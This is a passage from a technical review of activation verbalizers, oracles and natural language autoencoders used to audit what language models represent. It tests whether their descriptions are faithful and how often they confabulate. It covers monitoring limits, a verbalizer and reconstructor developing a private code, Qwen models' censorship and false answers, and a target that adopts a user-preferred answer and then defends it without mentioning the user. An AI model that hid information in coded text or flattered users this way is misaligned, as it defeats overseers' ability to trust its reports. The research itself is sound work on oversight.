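A verbalizer may fail to mention information that could be put into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can turn into the intended answer. The blind spots it reports came from the oracle's training, so an oracle trained differently could have named the same concepts. If labelled examples exist, a linear probe can at least show whether the activation contains a concept that the verbalizer never mentions.

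## Does the description come from the target model at all?

Suppose a target model learned in training that a man called Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan. It now processes a message in which he gives his name and mentions his childhood in Lahore. A researcher passes the activations to a verbalizer, asks which country he comes from, and gets the right answer. The target may have retrieved the fact when it processed the name, so that the verbalizer found "Pakistan" in the activations. But the activations may preserve only the word "Lahore", and the verbalizer may have inferred the country from it. Or they may preserve only the name, and the verbalizer may have inferred Pakistan because the name is common there.

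The researcher learns something new about the target only if the target recalled the fact. Li and colleagues call such information *privileged*, a term from philosophy for knowledge of an agent's state that nobody can observe directly. They count information about a language model as privileged if researchers can get it by inspecting the model's internals but not by outside methods such as prompting. In text inversion, the verbalizer uses the activations to recover the input and answers from it, but the researcher already has that input. A verbalizer that answers from its own knowledge may not need the activations at all.

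All three routes lead to "Pakistan", so a correct answer doesn't show which one produced it. Suppose someone teaches the target that Aziz comes from France, and gives it only the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz". The text mentions no country, the verbalizer's own knowledge points to Pakistan, and only the target's training points to France. Li and colleagues ran this experiment and two others that show why the more common tests can't settle the question.

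### Answering from the text alone

The usual tests take short passages that mention some subject and ask a question about it, such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave the passage and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B, without any activations. They compared its answers with those of a LatentQA verbalizer, which had the activations but not the passage. As mentioned earlier, both averaged 0.64 over six kinds of fact, and untrained patching averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the text-only copy averaged 0.68, the verbalizer 0.61 and patching 0.27. (The patching scores are also unstable. The average for Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the jobs one after another instead of in parallel.)

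Li and colleagues argue that a verbalizer using privileged information should have scored higher than the text-only copy. This seems too strong, because the target, the verbalizer and the text-only copy all start from the same weights, so the target encodes no more about currencies than the text-only copy does. Even a verbalizer that read the activations perfectly would probably only tie. The tie does show that these tests cannot distinguish a verbalizer that reads the target's activations from one that answers without reading them.

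They next tested whether the activations preserve enough of the passage for text inversion to work. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million web passages to reproduce each passage word for word from its layer 15 activations. With the activations of every token, the reconstructions were nearly exact, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. With only the last token's activation, the best score was 13. Those reconstructions kept the sentence structure but changed the names. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

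An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text alone. The table gives its accuracy when the reconstruction used every token's activation.

| Question | LatentQA verbalizer | Original text only | Reconstructed text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
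| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The verbalizer did better than the text-only model on the two questions about athletes, but even this lead may be due to answer length. An answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and the text-only model had not learned to answer briefly.

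Text reconstructed from a single activation still led to the right currency 44% of the time, but to the right constellation only 5% of the time. Patching an activation from the same layer, with one output per item, did worse on five of the six kinds of fact. So text inversion could explain verbalizers' results on these tests, though only partly for single activations. The experiment does not show that verbalizers work this way.

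*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on text inversion. An inverter reconstructs a text of up to 64 tokens from the activation of its last token, without seeing any question. A separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction, so researchers can read the text each answer is based on. On questions about Llama 3.1 8B's input, the method scored 0.608, compared with 0.475 for a LatentQA verbalizer and 0.423 for an activation oracle.

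Much of that lead depends on how they trained the inverter. After ordinary training it scored 0.458, slightly below the LatentQA verbalizer. The rest came from four rounds of preference training, and the same model judged the reconstructions in those rounds and later graded the test. This training also made the text more repetitive. Still, a system that only reconstructs the input can match or beat verbalizers trained to answer questions, at least when the questions are about the input.

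### How good is the text-only reader?

Whether a probe beats a text-only reader depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, using 32 wordings of the request. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it was given NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it was given the text itself. This suggests that Qwen's activations contain information that it doesn't use when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone. An auditor who has a stronger model than the target may therefore gain little from the descriptions on these tasks, although they remain evidence of what Qwen represents.

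A text-only reader with the same weights as the target computes much the same activations as it processes the text, so it isn't really working without them. Bauer and colleagues trained such a reader on the same tasks as their oracle, but gave it the full text up to the relevant point instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran the comparison only once, early in their project, and do not consider it strong evidence.

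Bauer and colleagues also point out that if such a reader matched oracles on every task, oracles would have no advantage for monitoring, where the aim is to find out what a model is doing and the text is available anyway. Oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, and they could still help audit a model that differs from the reader.

### When the target and the verbalizer know different things

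For the experiment with conflicting knowledge, Li and colleagues made up 72 people and gave each a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They made three versions of this data set, PersonaQA. In the plausible version, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes Argentine barbecue and skiing. In the fantasy version, both the names and the facts are invented, as with Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, whose favourite sport is zephyrball.

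Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each version to serve as a target. The verbalizer had been trained on LatentQA, not on any of the three versions. Each target processed only a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", which did not appear in its training data. The verbalizer then had to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for" from the target's activations.

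| Fact | Plausible target | Shuffled target | Fantasy target | Shuffled target, scored against the plausible facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Music genre | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

When the target had learned the plausible facts, the verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, this fell to 3%. The last column shows that in 94% of cases the verbalizer instead named the country that the name suggests, which comes from the plausible version that this target had never seen. It named the plausible country more often for this target than for the one that had learned it, which is hard to explain if it was using the target's knowledge.

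Patching scored higher on two kinds of shuffled fact, with 24% for sports and 27% for board games, but it again had 32 attempts at each question. When the researchers gave a text-only Llama 32 attempts too, it scored 19% on both, so lucky guesses among a small number of well-known sports and games explain most of patching's apparent success.

The zeros for the fantasy version could mean that the verbalizer failed to read the facts from the target's activations, or that the facts weren't there. The target had learned the facts, since it correctly completed 50% to 92% of sentences about these people, depending on the kind of fact, while the original Llama completed none. But a model can store a fact without recalling it at a given moment. Recalling a favourite board game would do little to help the target process "My name is Gravos Brixuna", so the activations may not have contained that fact.

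A follow-up experiment helps somewhat. The researchers made up 200 more fantasy people, with at most ten possible answers for each kind of fact. They trained the target on all 200. They trained the verbalizer on 160 of them before its LatentQA training, then used the other 40 for the test. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, the verbalizer was right 24% of the time, compared with 35% for patching and 25% for a linear probe trained on the target's activations. Random guessing would be right at least 10% of the time.

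Li and colleagues conclude that a verbalizer may have to share the target's knowledge to describe it. However, the verbalizer had only become familiar with the possible answers, such as the existence of a country called Veloria, and had learned nothing about the 40 people in the test. The linear probe's low score also suggests that the activations encoded the facts only weakly, although 160 examples are very few to train a probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers.

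In the reverse experiment, which is easier to interpret, the verbalizer had been trained on facts about the fantasy people, but the target was an ordinary Llama that had not. A verbalizer that only reported facts stored in the target should have scored zero, but this one averaged 27%, and patching averaged 37%. Some of the correct answers may be guesses from a short list, but none can have come from facts stored in the target. The verbalizer can evidently recognise a name in the activations and supply the rest itself. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* formalises this as descriptions that draw on the verbalizer's processing and not on the target's.

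The verbalizer's answer can also come from the question. In one test, the text was about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin, and the question presented a wrong currency as certain. The verbalizer replied, "The official currency is indeed the Shekel." When the question presented a wrong currency only as an unsure guess, the verbalizer corrected it to the New Zealand dollar.

### Activation oracles on safety-relevant tasks

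Li and colleagues did not test activation oracles, which are trained on a wider range of tasks. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tests the oracles released for Qwen3 models. The oracles performed at or near chance on all three tasks where recovering nearby text cannot help.

In one task, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target had written any of it. It gave the same few numbers every time, such as "10" and "12", even when the true answer was 138 or −8369. In another task, the target adopted an answer only because the user preferred it, then defended it without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably tell this reasoning from honest reasoning.

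The third task used problems with missing information, such as a question about a swimming pool that gives its floor area but not its length and width. The researchers collected 54 neutral phrases, like "That means we only need to", that the target wrote for both complete and incomplete problems. The oracle therefore received activations from identical words in different contexts. It gave the same verdict in both contexts for 53 of the 54 phrases and never identified what was missing. Activations at these phrases can still carry information about the original problem, so an oracle that recovered the whole prompt might have passed, but this one apparently doesn't recover text from that far back.

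The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a reasoning model was about to backtrack (abandon its current line of thought). It received activations from only a few tokens, typically around the word "Wait". About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers excluded cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text.

They then edited the earlier reasoning so that the target would backtrack for a different reason, while the tokens given to the oracle stayed the same. In one case, the target was checking that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and in the edited version it checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed to mention the units digit. But the words "units digit" appeared in the text just before the probed tokens, and every other correct change also repeated a nearby keyword. The oracle must have got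 these words from the activations, since it never saw the text, but anyone could have found them by reading the text. The test had only 15 edited examples, partly because many edits stopped the target from backtracking.

Facts that the verbalizer learned in its own training caused a different problem. Qwen3 models have learned about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 but often refuse to discuss them or give false answers. When the researchers asked an oracle whether the target was hiding something about such a subject, it answered yes and sometimes gave details. The oracle is itself a fine-tuned Qwen model and had learned the same facts. It produced the censored information even more readily when given no activations. Training a model as an oracle seems to weaken its censorship, and someone who saw only the answers could easily mistake them for concealed information read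 from the target's activations.

The oracles did show some signal on narrower tasks:

- They noticed when the researchers had steered the target slightly towards talking like a pirate, before the change was visible in its output.
- They could often pick the reason for backtracking from four options. They got 66% right, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the probed tokens, but there were only 15 questions.
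- They predicted the tokens before and after an activation better than a text-only model did.

Oracles train mostly on predicting nearby tokens, which is by definition close to text inversion. The steering result is more interesting because the text contained no sign of the pirate, so the information had to come from the activations.

Bauer and colleagues dispute part of this, having found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a similar test of whether the target was giving in to the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, with an AUROC of 0.83. The bias toward "No" probably doesn't explain the whole failure in the earlier study, since that study also measured AUROC and got only 0.60, though with just 20 prompts.

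Their point about backtracking is stronger. The oracle's explanations scored 1.26 out of 5 when it was given only the last activation and 2.10 when it was given the last 50, which was better than Qwen3-8B did when it read the full text. The earlier study may have given its oracle too few activations. More activations also make text inversion easier, but inversion alone would not normally let the oracle outscore a model that already has the text. A fairer comparison would be with a text-only reader that had the same training as the oracle, like the one Bauer and colleagues tried briefly.

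### Secrets that the text does not contain

The best reply to these objections is that probes can recover facts that appear nowhere in the text. Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of the shuffled PersonaQA test because the original data were not public. Their oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. In Li and colleagues' shuffled test, the LatentQA verbalizer averaged 3.5%. The studies used different people and target models, but both took the facts from the same kind of shuffled list, so an oracle could not have inferred them from the names.

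The Taboo experiments by Torrielli and colleagues are more convincing because they changed the target model while keeping the text and the verbalizer the same. The verbalizer described three versions of a model, and it named each version's own secret word much more often than the other two words. Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain this difference. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* uses similar reasoning when it subtracts one model's activations from another's.

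These results refute the strongest form of the objection, that verbalizers can only repeat the input or draw on their own knowledge, but they don't show where any particular description comes from. The oracles for open models were still wrong about 86% of the time on the shuffled facts, and they gave their wrong answers without warning. The secrets were also unusually prominent, since the target had trained on them many times. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their narrowly fine-tuned models are simpler than realistic ones. A suspicion that comes up once in an ordinary conversation may leave a much weaker trace.

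These replies also don't address the zeros on the fantasy facts, because "moon", "ship" and "snow" are ordinary words and the shuffled PersonaQA facts use real countries and foods. A verbalizer can evidently report a fact it didn't learn in training, such as which word a model is hiding, but it is still unclear whether it can report something it has no word for.

### Are the descriptions too short to copy the text?

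Another reply, which applies only to NLAs, is that their descriptions are too short to repeat a long input word for word. But recovering just the last few words can earn much of the reconstruction score. Bazzani and Mossing list repeating the context as a "degenerate" way to satisfy the training objective, and the length limit doesn't prevent milder versions of this, such as a close summary. It also doesn't stop a description from repeating a short prompt in full, such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz".

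A length limit also doesn't stop the verbalizer from adding details from its own knowledge. An NLA that recovers only the name could still write that the speaker is probably Pakistani, and if the target represents something similar, this guess could even improve the reconstruction.

The choice of question matters more than the length of the description. In the black-square test that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, a good reader could work out from the questions whether the marked options are correct. Bazzani and Mossing changed the test so that the square marks the correct option 30 times and then a wrong one. If the target answers the last question wrongly, the description has to reveal whether the square misled it. The researchers check this by removing the misleading square and running the target again. The result of that second run isn't in the transcript, so someone reading the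 transcript can only guess it.

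## How often are fluent descriptions false, and does training fix it?

A verbalizer can read an activation and still describe it wrongly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how often this happens by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims and checked them against the text. The text supported about 64% of the claims about its theme, 28% of those naming an entity, and 24% of those about details such as quotations.

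Most of the false claims were on topic. For a text about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the NLA got the dynasty right but also mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's official annals, which the text did not name. Such errors are hard to notice without the text at hand, because an informed reader would expect to find these details there.

Claims that an NLA repeats across several tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers found this by running the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counting how often each claim about the final token also appeared at earlier ones. They therefore read descriptions for themes and repeated points and give little weight to a single detail. But a verbalizer can also repeat a mistake, as the NLAs did when they kept mentioning "book" for models that were hiding other words.

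These figures concern only claims about the input text. They don't measure how often an NLA is right about a plan or a suspicion inside the target model. Nobody can check those claims, and it would be optimistic to assume that an NLA is more accurate about them.

### Invented answers and reworded questions

Activation oracles also make things up, and their fabrications can be harder to recognise because they can draw on the theme of the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a confident but unrelated explanation about making brand names memorable.

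Other oracles often give vague answers. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a longer account of the safety-relevant tests described earlier, reports 77 answers about a model's reasoning on problems in mathematics, physics and logic. Claude Opus, acting as judge, classed 49.4% of them as vague or generic. Some of the specific answers made the familiar error of describing the right kind of problem but the wrong example of it. When the target was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle described arranging the letters of "BANANA", which also involves arranging objects some of which are identical.

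An oracle that makes only vague claims can't be shown to be wrong. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles "confidently hallucinate when pushed to be specific". When Bauer and colleagues replaced the LatentQA questions with better ones, hallucination at first got worse, which they attribute to the oracle making more specific claims. Apart from that first step, their score for avoiding hallucination rose steadily from 68.8% to 84.6%, but they still describe hallucination as frequent.

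An oracle's answer also depends on how the question is worded. The shifts of up to 10% that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw came from simple rewordings, such as "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" in place of "Why did the assistant answer with this?" *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) found a much larger effect in a small experiment. The target, Qwen3-8B, had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car must be there, but Qwen nearly always recommended walking. For 16 of these replies, Jo gave an oracle the activations from a few tokens starting at the recommendation, so the oracle only had to recover an answer already in the text.

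| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 |

The activations were the same each time. An auditor who tried only the first question would have concluded that the oracle could not read the recommendation.

The last question makes the oracle choose an answer even when the activations contain nothing relevant. When Jo asked it about activations from unrelated prompts, on topics such as philosophy and recipes, the oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 usable cases. An answer of "drive" is therefore very weak evidence of what the activations encode, though "walk" is somewhat informative. Testing the oracle on unrelated prompts was necessary to find this out. Asking the oracle how sure it is doesn't help either, since Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp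 found that oracles' numerical confidence ratings give no useful signal.

### Does more training reduce false claims?

An NLA's descriptions become more informative as training goes on, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat throughout reinforcement learning. The quality of the writing steadily declined over the same period.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, report something worse. They evaluated descriptions with three separate judges, each an instance of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that saw only what its task required:

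- The utility judge saw the description without the source text and had to answer questions about the text, pick its true continuation from ten candidates, or predict whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.
- The source-support judge saw both, split the description into assertions and labelled each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It had to quote the text for either of the first two labels.
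- The writing judge saw only the description and counted unclear wording, internal contradictions and needless repetition.

Separating the judges matters because a false sentence can be useful and well written. The table shows results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The last column is the average over 12 kinds of question, including topic, sentiment and verb tense.

| Target model | Assertions unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description they take up | Questions answered correctly from the description |
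|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

One of their examples shows how a mostly false description can still be informative. In the source, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen NLA's description correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but it offered three other names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", which sound a little like Grizzell.

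To see how these errors develop, Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs with Anthropic's recipe for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and a third open model, Apertus v1.5 8B. They compared FVE at successive checkpoints with an index of how much the descriptions had deteriorated since the warm start:

index = ½ (unsupported share now / unsupported share at start + writing defects now / writing defects at start)

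The correlation between FVE and this index was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These correlations are less damning than they seem, partly because anything that changes steadily over a training run will correlate with FVE, which also changes steadily. The index also seems to reflect mainly the writing. Writing defects rose by 0.71 to 1.00 per description, which must have at least doubled them, while the share of unsupported assertions rose by at most 11 percentage points from an already high level.

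The disagreement with Anthropic is therefore narrower than the contrast between a flat rate and a strong correlation suggests. Both groups found that the writing got worse and that false claims did not become rarer. Whether false claims become more common may depend on the set-up. Anthropic used Claude models, warm-start text written by Claude Opus 4.5 and a Haiku judge on text resembling training data. Lek and colleagues used models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, warm-start text written by a Qwen model and a DeepSeek judge, mostly on examples from classification data sets. Their judge left out predictions about upcoming text and claims about hidden computation, so, like Anthropic's check, it did not test the claims auditors care about most.

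Training did make the descriptions more specific to their source. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The utility judge answered a question on which the two texts differ, first with the right text's description and then with the other's. The score is

separation = log [P(correct answer | right description) / P(correct answer | other description)]

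It rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 at the warm start to between 1.2 and 2.4, depending on the model, but most of the rise came from the wrong description becoming more misleading. The right description raised the typical probability of a correct answer from 50% (chance) to 60–67% at the warm start and 68–82% later in training. Even then, a reader who had only the description would often be wrong about who lent the book.

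### What happens if the warm start is false?

A study that Lek and colleagues cite tested how much of Claude's warm-start guesses survives reinforcement learning. The two researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B with Anthropic's code and changed only what Claude wrote for the warm start.

In the first experiment, all of Claude's guesses ended with the same sentence, that Carthage must be destroyed, which had no plausible connection to what Qwen encoded. After the warm start, the verbalizer added this sentence to all its descriptions. It disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run. That makes sense because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never varies cannot help the reconstructor tell one activation from another.

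The second experiment made the irrelevant material harder to remove by having Claude work a love of Carthage into the guesses. One guess said that a list of shops had momentum "like Carthage's legendary merchant networks". In training, 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6% did after 200. By the end, 0.2% did, and none expressed affection for it. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove content that takes up space without helping reconstruction, although the style of the warm start persists, as the layout of NLA descriptions shows.

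In the third experiment, the researchers asked Claude for guesses that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 score the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts, with partial credit for claims that were partly right. They call a claim that fits the text "plausible" rather than "true" because nobody knows what a true account of the activation would be.

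| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two finished NLAs rebuild activations almost equally well, but one makes plausible claims about ten times as often as the other, a difference that can't be inferred from their FVE scores. Reinforcement learning slightly raised the share of plausible claims in the NLA that started near zero and lowered it in the one that started at 21%, so it evidently does little to make descriptions more truthful.

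The effect may be weaker elsewhere, because the study used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of Anthropic's usual training documents. The ordinary NLA's low figure is not peculiar to this training run, since the judge used by Lek and colleagues rated only 7.4% of the assertions from Anthropic's own NLA for the same model as supported, compared with 16.3% for their retrained version. The Opus NLA was right much more often than any of these, despite its lower FVE of 0.61.

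### Which words rebuild the activation?

The study gives two possible explanations for why a description that is nearly always false can work so well for reconstruction. The first is that the few true parts are enough. Even when Claude was told to write only falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an activation depends heavily on the token at its own position.

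An experiment in *Some observations about NLA explanations* supports this. Descriptions from the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B nearly always have three parts, covering the kind of document, a nearby phrase and the final token. Removing the first two parts hurt reconstruction only slightly, while removing the last hurt it far more. The warm-start researchers then trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, which reached an FVE of 0.67. In a quick follow-up, another NLA learned from a warm start that quoted the last 64 tokens of the text. After reinforcement learning, this NLA wrote loose imitations of the source, usually with the wrong details, and also reached an FVE of 0.67.

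The second explanation is that false claims are informative because they are wrong in a regular way. If the verbalizer tends to write about marbles when the text is about apples, the reconstructor can learn that marbles usually stand for apples. Both explanations could be true, but they predict different results from changing a false claim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from the Opus NLA's descriptions. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting an on-topic false claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns hold only on average. In any one description, they are too noisy for an auditor to identify the false claims by deleting claims one at a time.

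Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed claims instead of deleting them. For each of 1,517 specific claims by the released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B, Dingeto swapped in a false alternative and measured

grounding = reconstruction score of the original description − score of the changed description

With a threshold of 0.05, only 2.1% of claims counted as grounded, meaning that changing them made a noticeable difference. Dingeto regards this as a lower bound because the test detected only 28% of topics that the activation was known to encode. Still, the descriptions kept their reconstruction score when reworded and lost it when the content words were masked, so the score depends much more on the general subject than on any one detail. The activations may not have encoded the details, since simple probes recovered specific facts from them about three times less accurately than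 the subject.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a post about an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, suggests that specific details in a description affect FVE more than its topics and style do. A judge found about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the NLA's descriptions unsupported, yet replacing them all with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. The gap was wider on Anthropic's released NLAs (0.394 against 0.103).

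The results conflict partly because the tests differ. Dingeto changes one claim at a time, while the post changes all of them together, including quotations, which often contain the crucial last token. A new name can also change the subject. In one of the post's examples, "Bing Maps" becomes "Stripe Payment", which turns a text about maps into one about payments regardless of the rest of the description. Most likely, no single false name matters much, but the names together give the reconstructor information about the kind of text.

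### Do the verbalizer and reconstructor share a private code?

If false words help to rebuild activations, the two models may be using language in a way that human readers cannot follow. The extreme case is steganography, in which ordinary-looking text carries a hidden message, for example in its sentence order or choice of synonyms.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions hid information in their order or exact wording. They shuffled the bullet points, paraphrased the text or translated it into French, and gave the result to the reconstructor. These changes keep the meaning, so FVE should have dropped sharply if the information were hidden in this way. It dropped only a little, and the drop did not grow during training. FVE did fall substantially when they removed contradictory claims or summarised everything in two or three sentences. Both of these changes remove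 information that anyone could read, so the larger drops are not good evidence of a code.

These tests are convincing for codes in a text's form, but they can't detect a code in its content. If "marbles" has come to mean apples, a paraphrase or a French translation will still mention marbles.

Dingeto looked for codes of the second kind in a toy setting. The texts were short stories and marketplace scenes made from templates with slots for details, so every statement a small NLA made about them could be checked. In all five runs with standard training, the NLA came to make false statements that reconstruction depended on. In one scene, such a statement was about a detail that appeared in the text only after the point where the activation was taken. The activation could not have contained that detail, so the verbalizer was in effect using an otherwise useless part of the sentence to send other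 information.

Replacing the reconstructor exposed these codes. A second reconstructor, trained without seeing this verbalizer's output, could not have learned its private meanings. With the second reconstructor, the share of statements on which reconstruction depended fell from 53–89% to 8–23% for the slots with codes. The share held up for true statements, so the second reconstructor was not simply worse. Toy models trained on templates may be more prone to such codes than large models, but the same test could be tried on any NLA.

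### What squared error cannot reward

Lek and colleagues argue that the reconstruction loss causes part of the problem. Their example has four possible activations, all of length one and equally likely: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). Suppose the true activation is right, and the verbalizer writes "horizontal". This description is correct and rules out half the possibilities, so it should be rewarded.

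The reconstructor must output a single vector of length one. If that vector points right, its squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, for an average of 2. If the vector points up, the error is 2 in both cases. Every other output also averages 2. With no description, the best possible average over the four activations is still 2, so the true description doesn't reduce the average error.

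Now suppose the description had been "right or up". It also rules out half the possibilities, but these two vectors lie on the same side, and an answer halfway between them has an average error of only 0.59. In general, for vectors of length one,

lowest average error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the mean of the activations that fit the description. The loss can see a description only through this mean. "Horizontal" leaves the mean at zero, where it was before, and so the verbalizer has no reason to prefer it to an empty sentence or a false one.

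It is unclear how often this happens with real activations, because they rarely come in neat opposite pairs. The example proves that the loss can fail to reward correct information, but not that this is why NLAs generate false claims.

### Flow-NLA

The remedy that Lek and colleagues propose, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor an easier but more revealing task. Besides the description, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation,

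noisy copy = a·h + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

where ε is random noise, and it has to work out what noise was added. This is the task on which image generators train. A description now helps if it rules out activations that the noisy copy alone would leave open.

In the example with four directions, suppose b is 0.6 times a and the noisy copy of (1, 0), after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5). That point is almost as close to up as to right. Without a description, the best estimate is a compromise at about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The word "horizontal" rules out up, so the best estimate moves to about (0.91, 0). The description, which didn't help before, now reduces the error to below 0.01.

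The verbalizer's reward adds up the reconstructor's errors over many noise levels:

reward = −½ ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ, for λ from −8 to 8

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ = log(a²/b²) is high when the copy is nearly clean and low when it is mostly noise. Neither extreme is useful by itself, because a nearly clean copy reveals the activation regardless of the description, and with pure noise the reconstructor is back to guessing the mean. Nearly all the differences between competing descriptions came from values of λ between −4 and 4. With ideal reconstructors, "horizontal" scores about 0.69 higher than an empty description. That is the natural logarithm of 2, or one bit, which is the information gained by ruling out two of four equally likely directions.

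Lek and colleagues kept the rest of the recipe largely the same and compared the finished NLAs.

| Target model | Training | Assertions unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
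| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions had fewer unsupported assertions and fewer defects for all three models. They were about as useful for answering questions, but slightly less useful for predicting how Qwen and Apertus would respond to a user. Most of their assertions are still unsupported. The unsupported share stayed near or below its level at the warm start, so Flow-NLA mainly prevents further training from raising it.

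It is not obvious why it prevents the damage. The argument about the mean explains how an NLA could come to leave out true information, but does little to explain why it would stop adding false names. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward still favours any wording that helps predict the activation. They also changed how descriptions are scored, using an average of the reconstructor's recent versions, and they caution that differences in how they ran the models limit conclusions about the cause.

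### Rewarding names that occur in the text

A more direct remedy is to check descriptions against the source text during training. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* adds a second term to the verbalizer's reward, a score equal to the share of names and numbers in the description that also occur in the source text. If a description mentions Jake and the number 17, and only Jake is in the text, the score is 0.5. Over 800 further training steps, the average score rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419.

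This is good evidence that an NLA does not need its false details. True details worked equally well for reconstruction, but standard training did not reward them over false ones. Ten language models acting as judges also preferred the new descriptions 83.6% of the time. When they compared descriptions from before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, they chose the later ones only 54.5% of the time, which could be due to chance.

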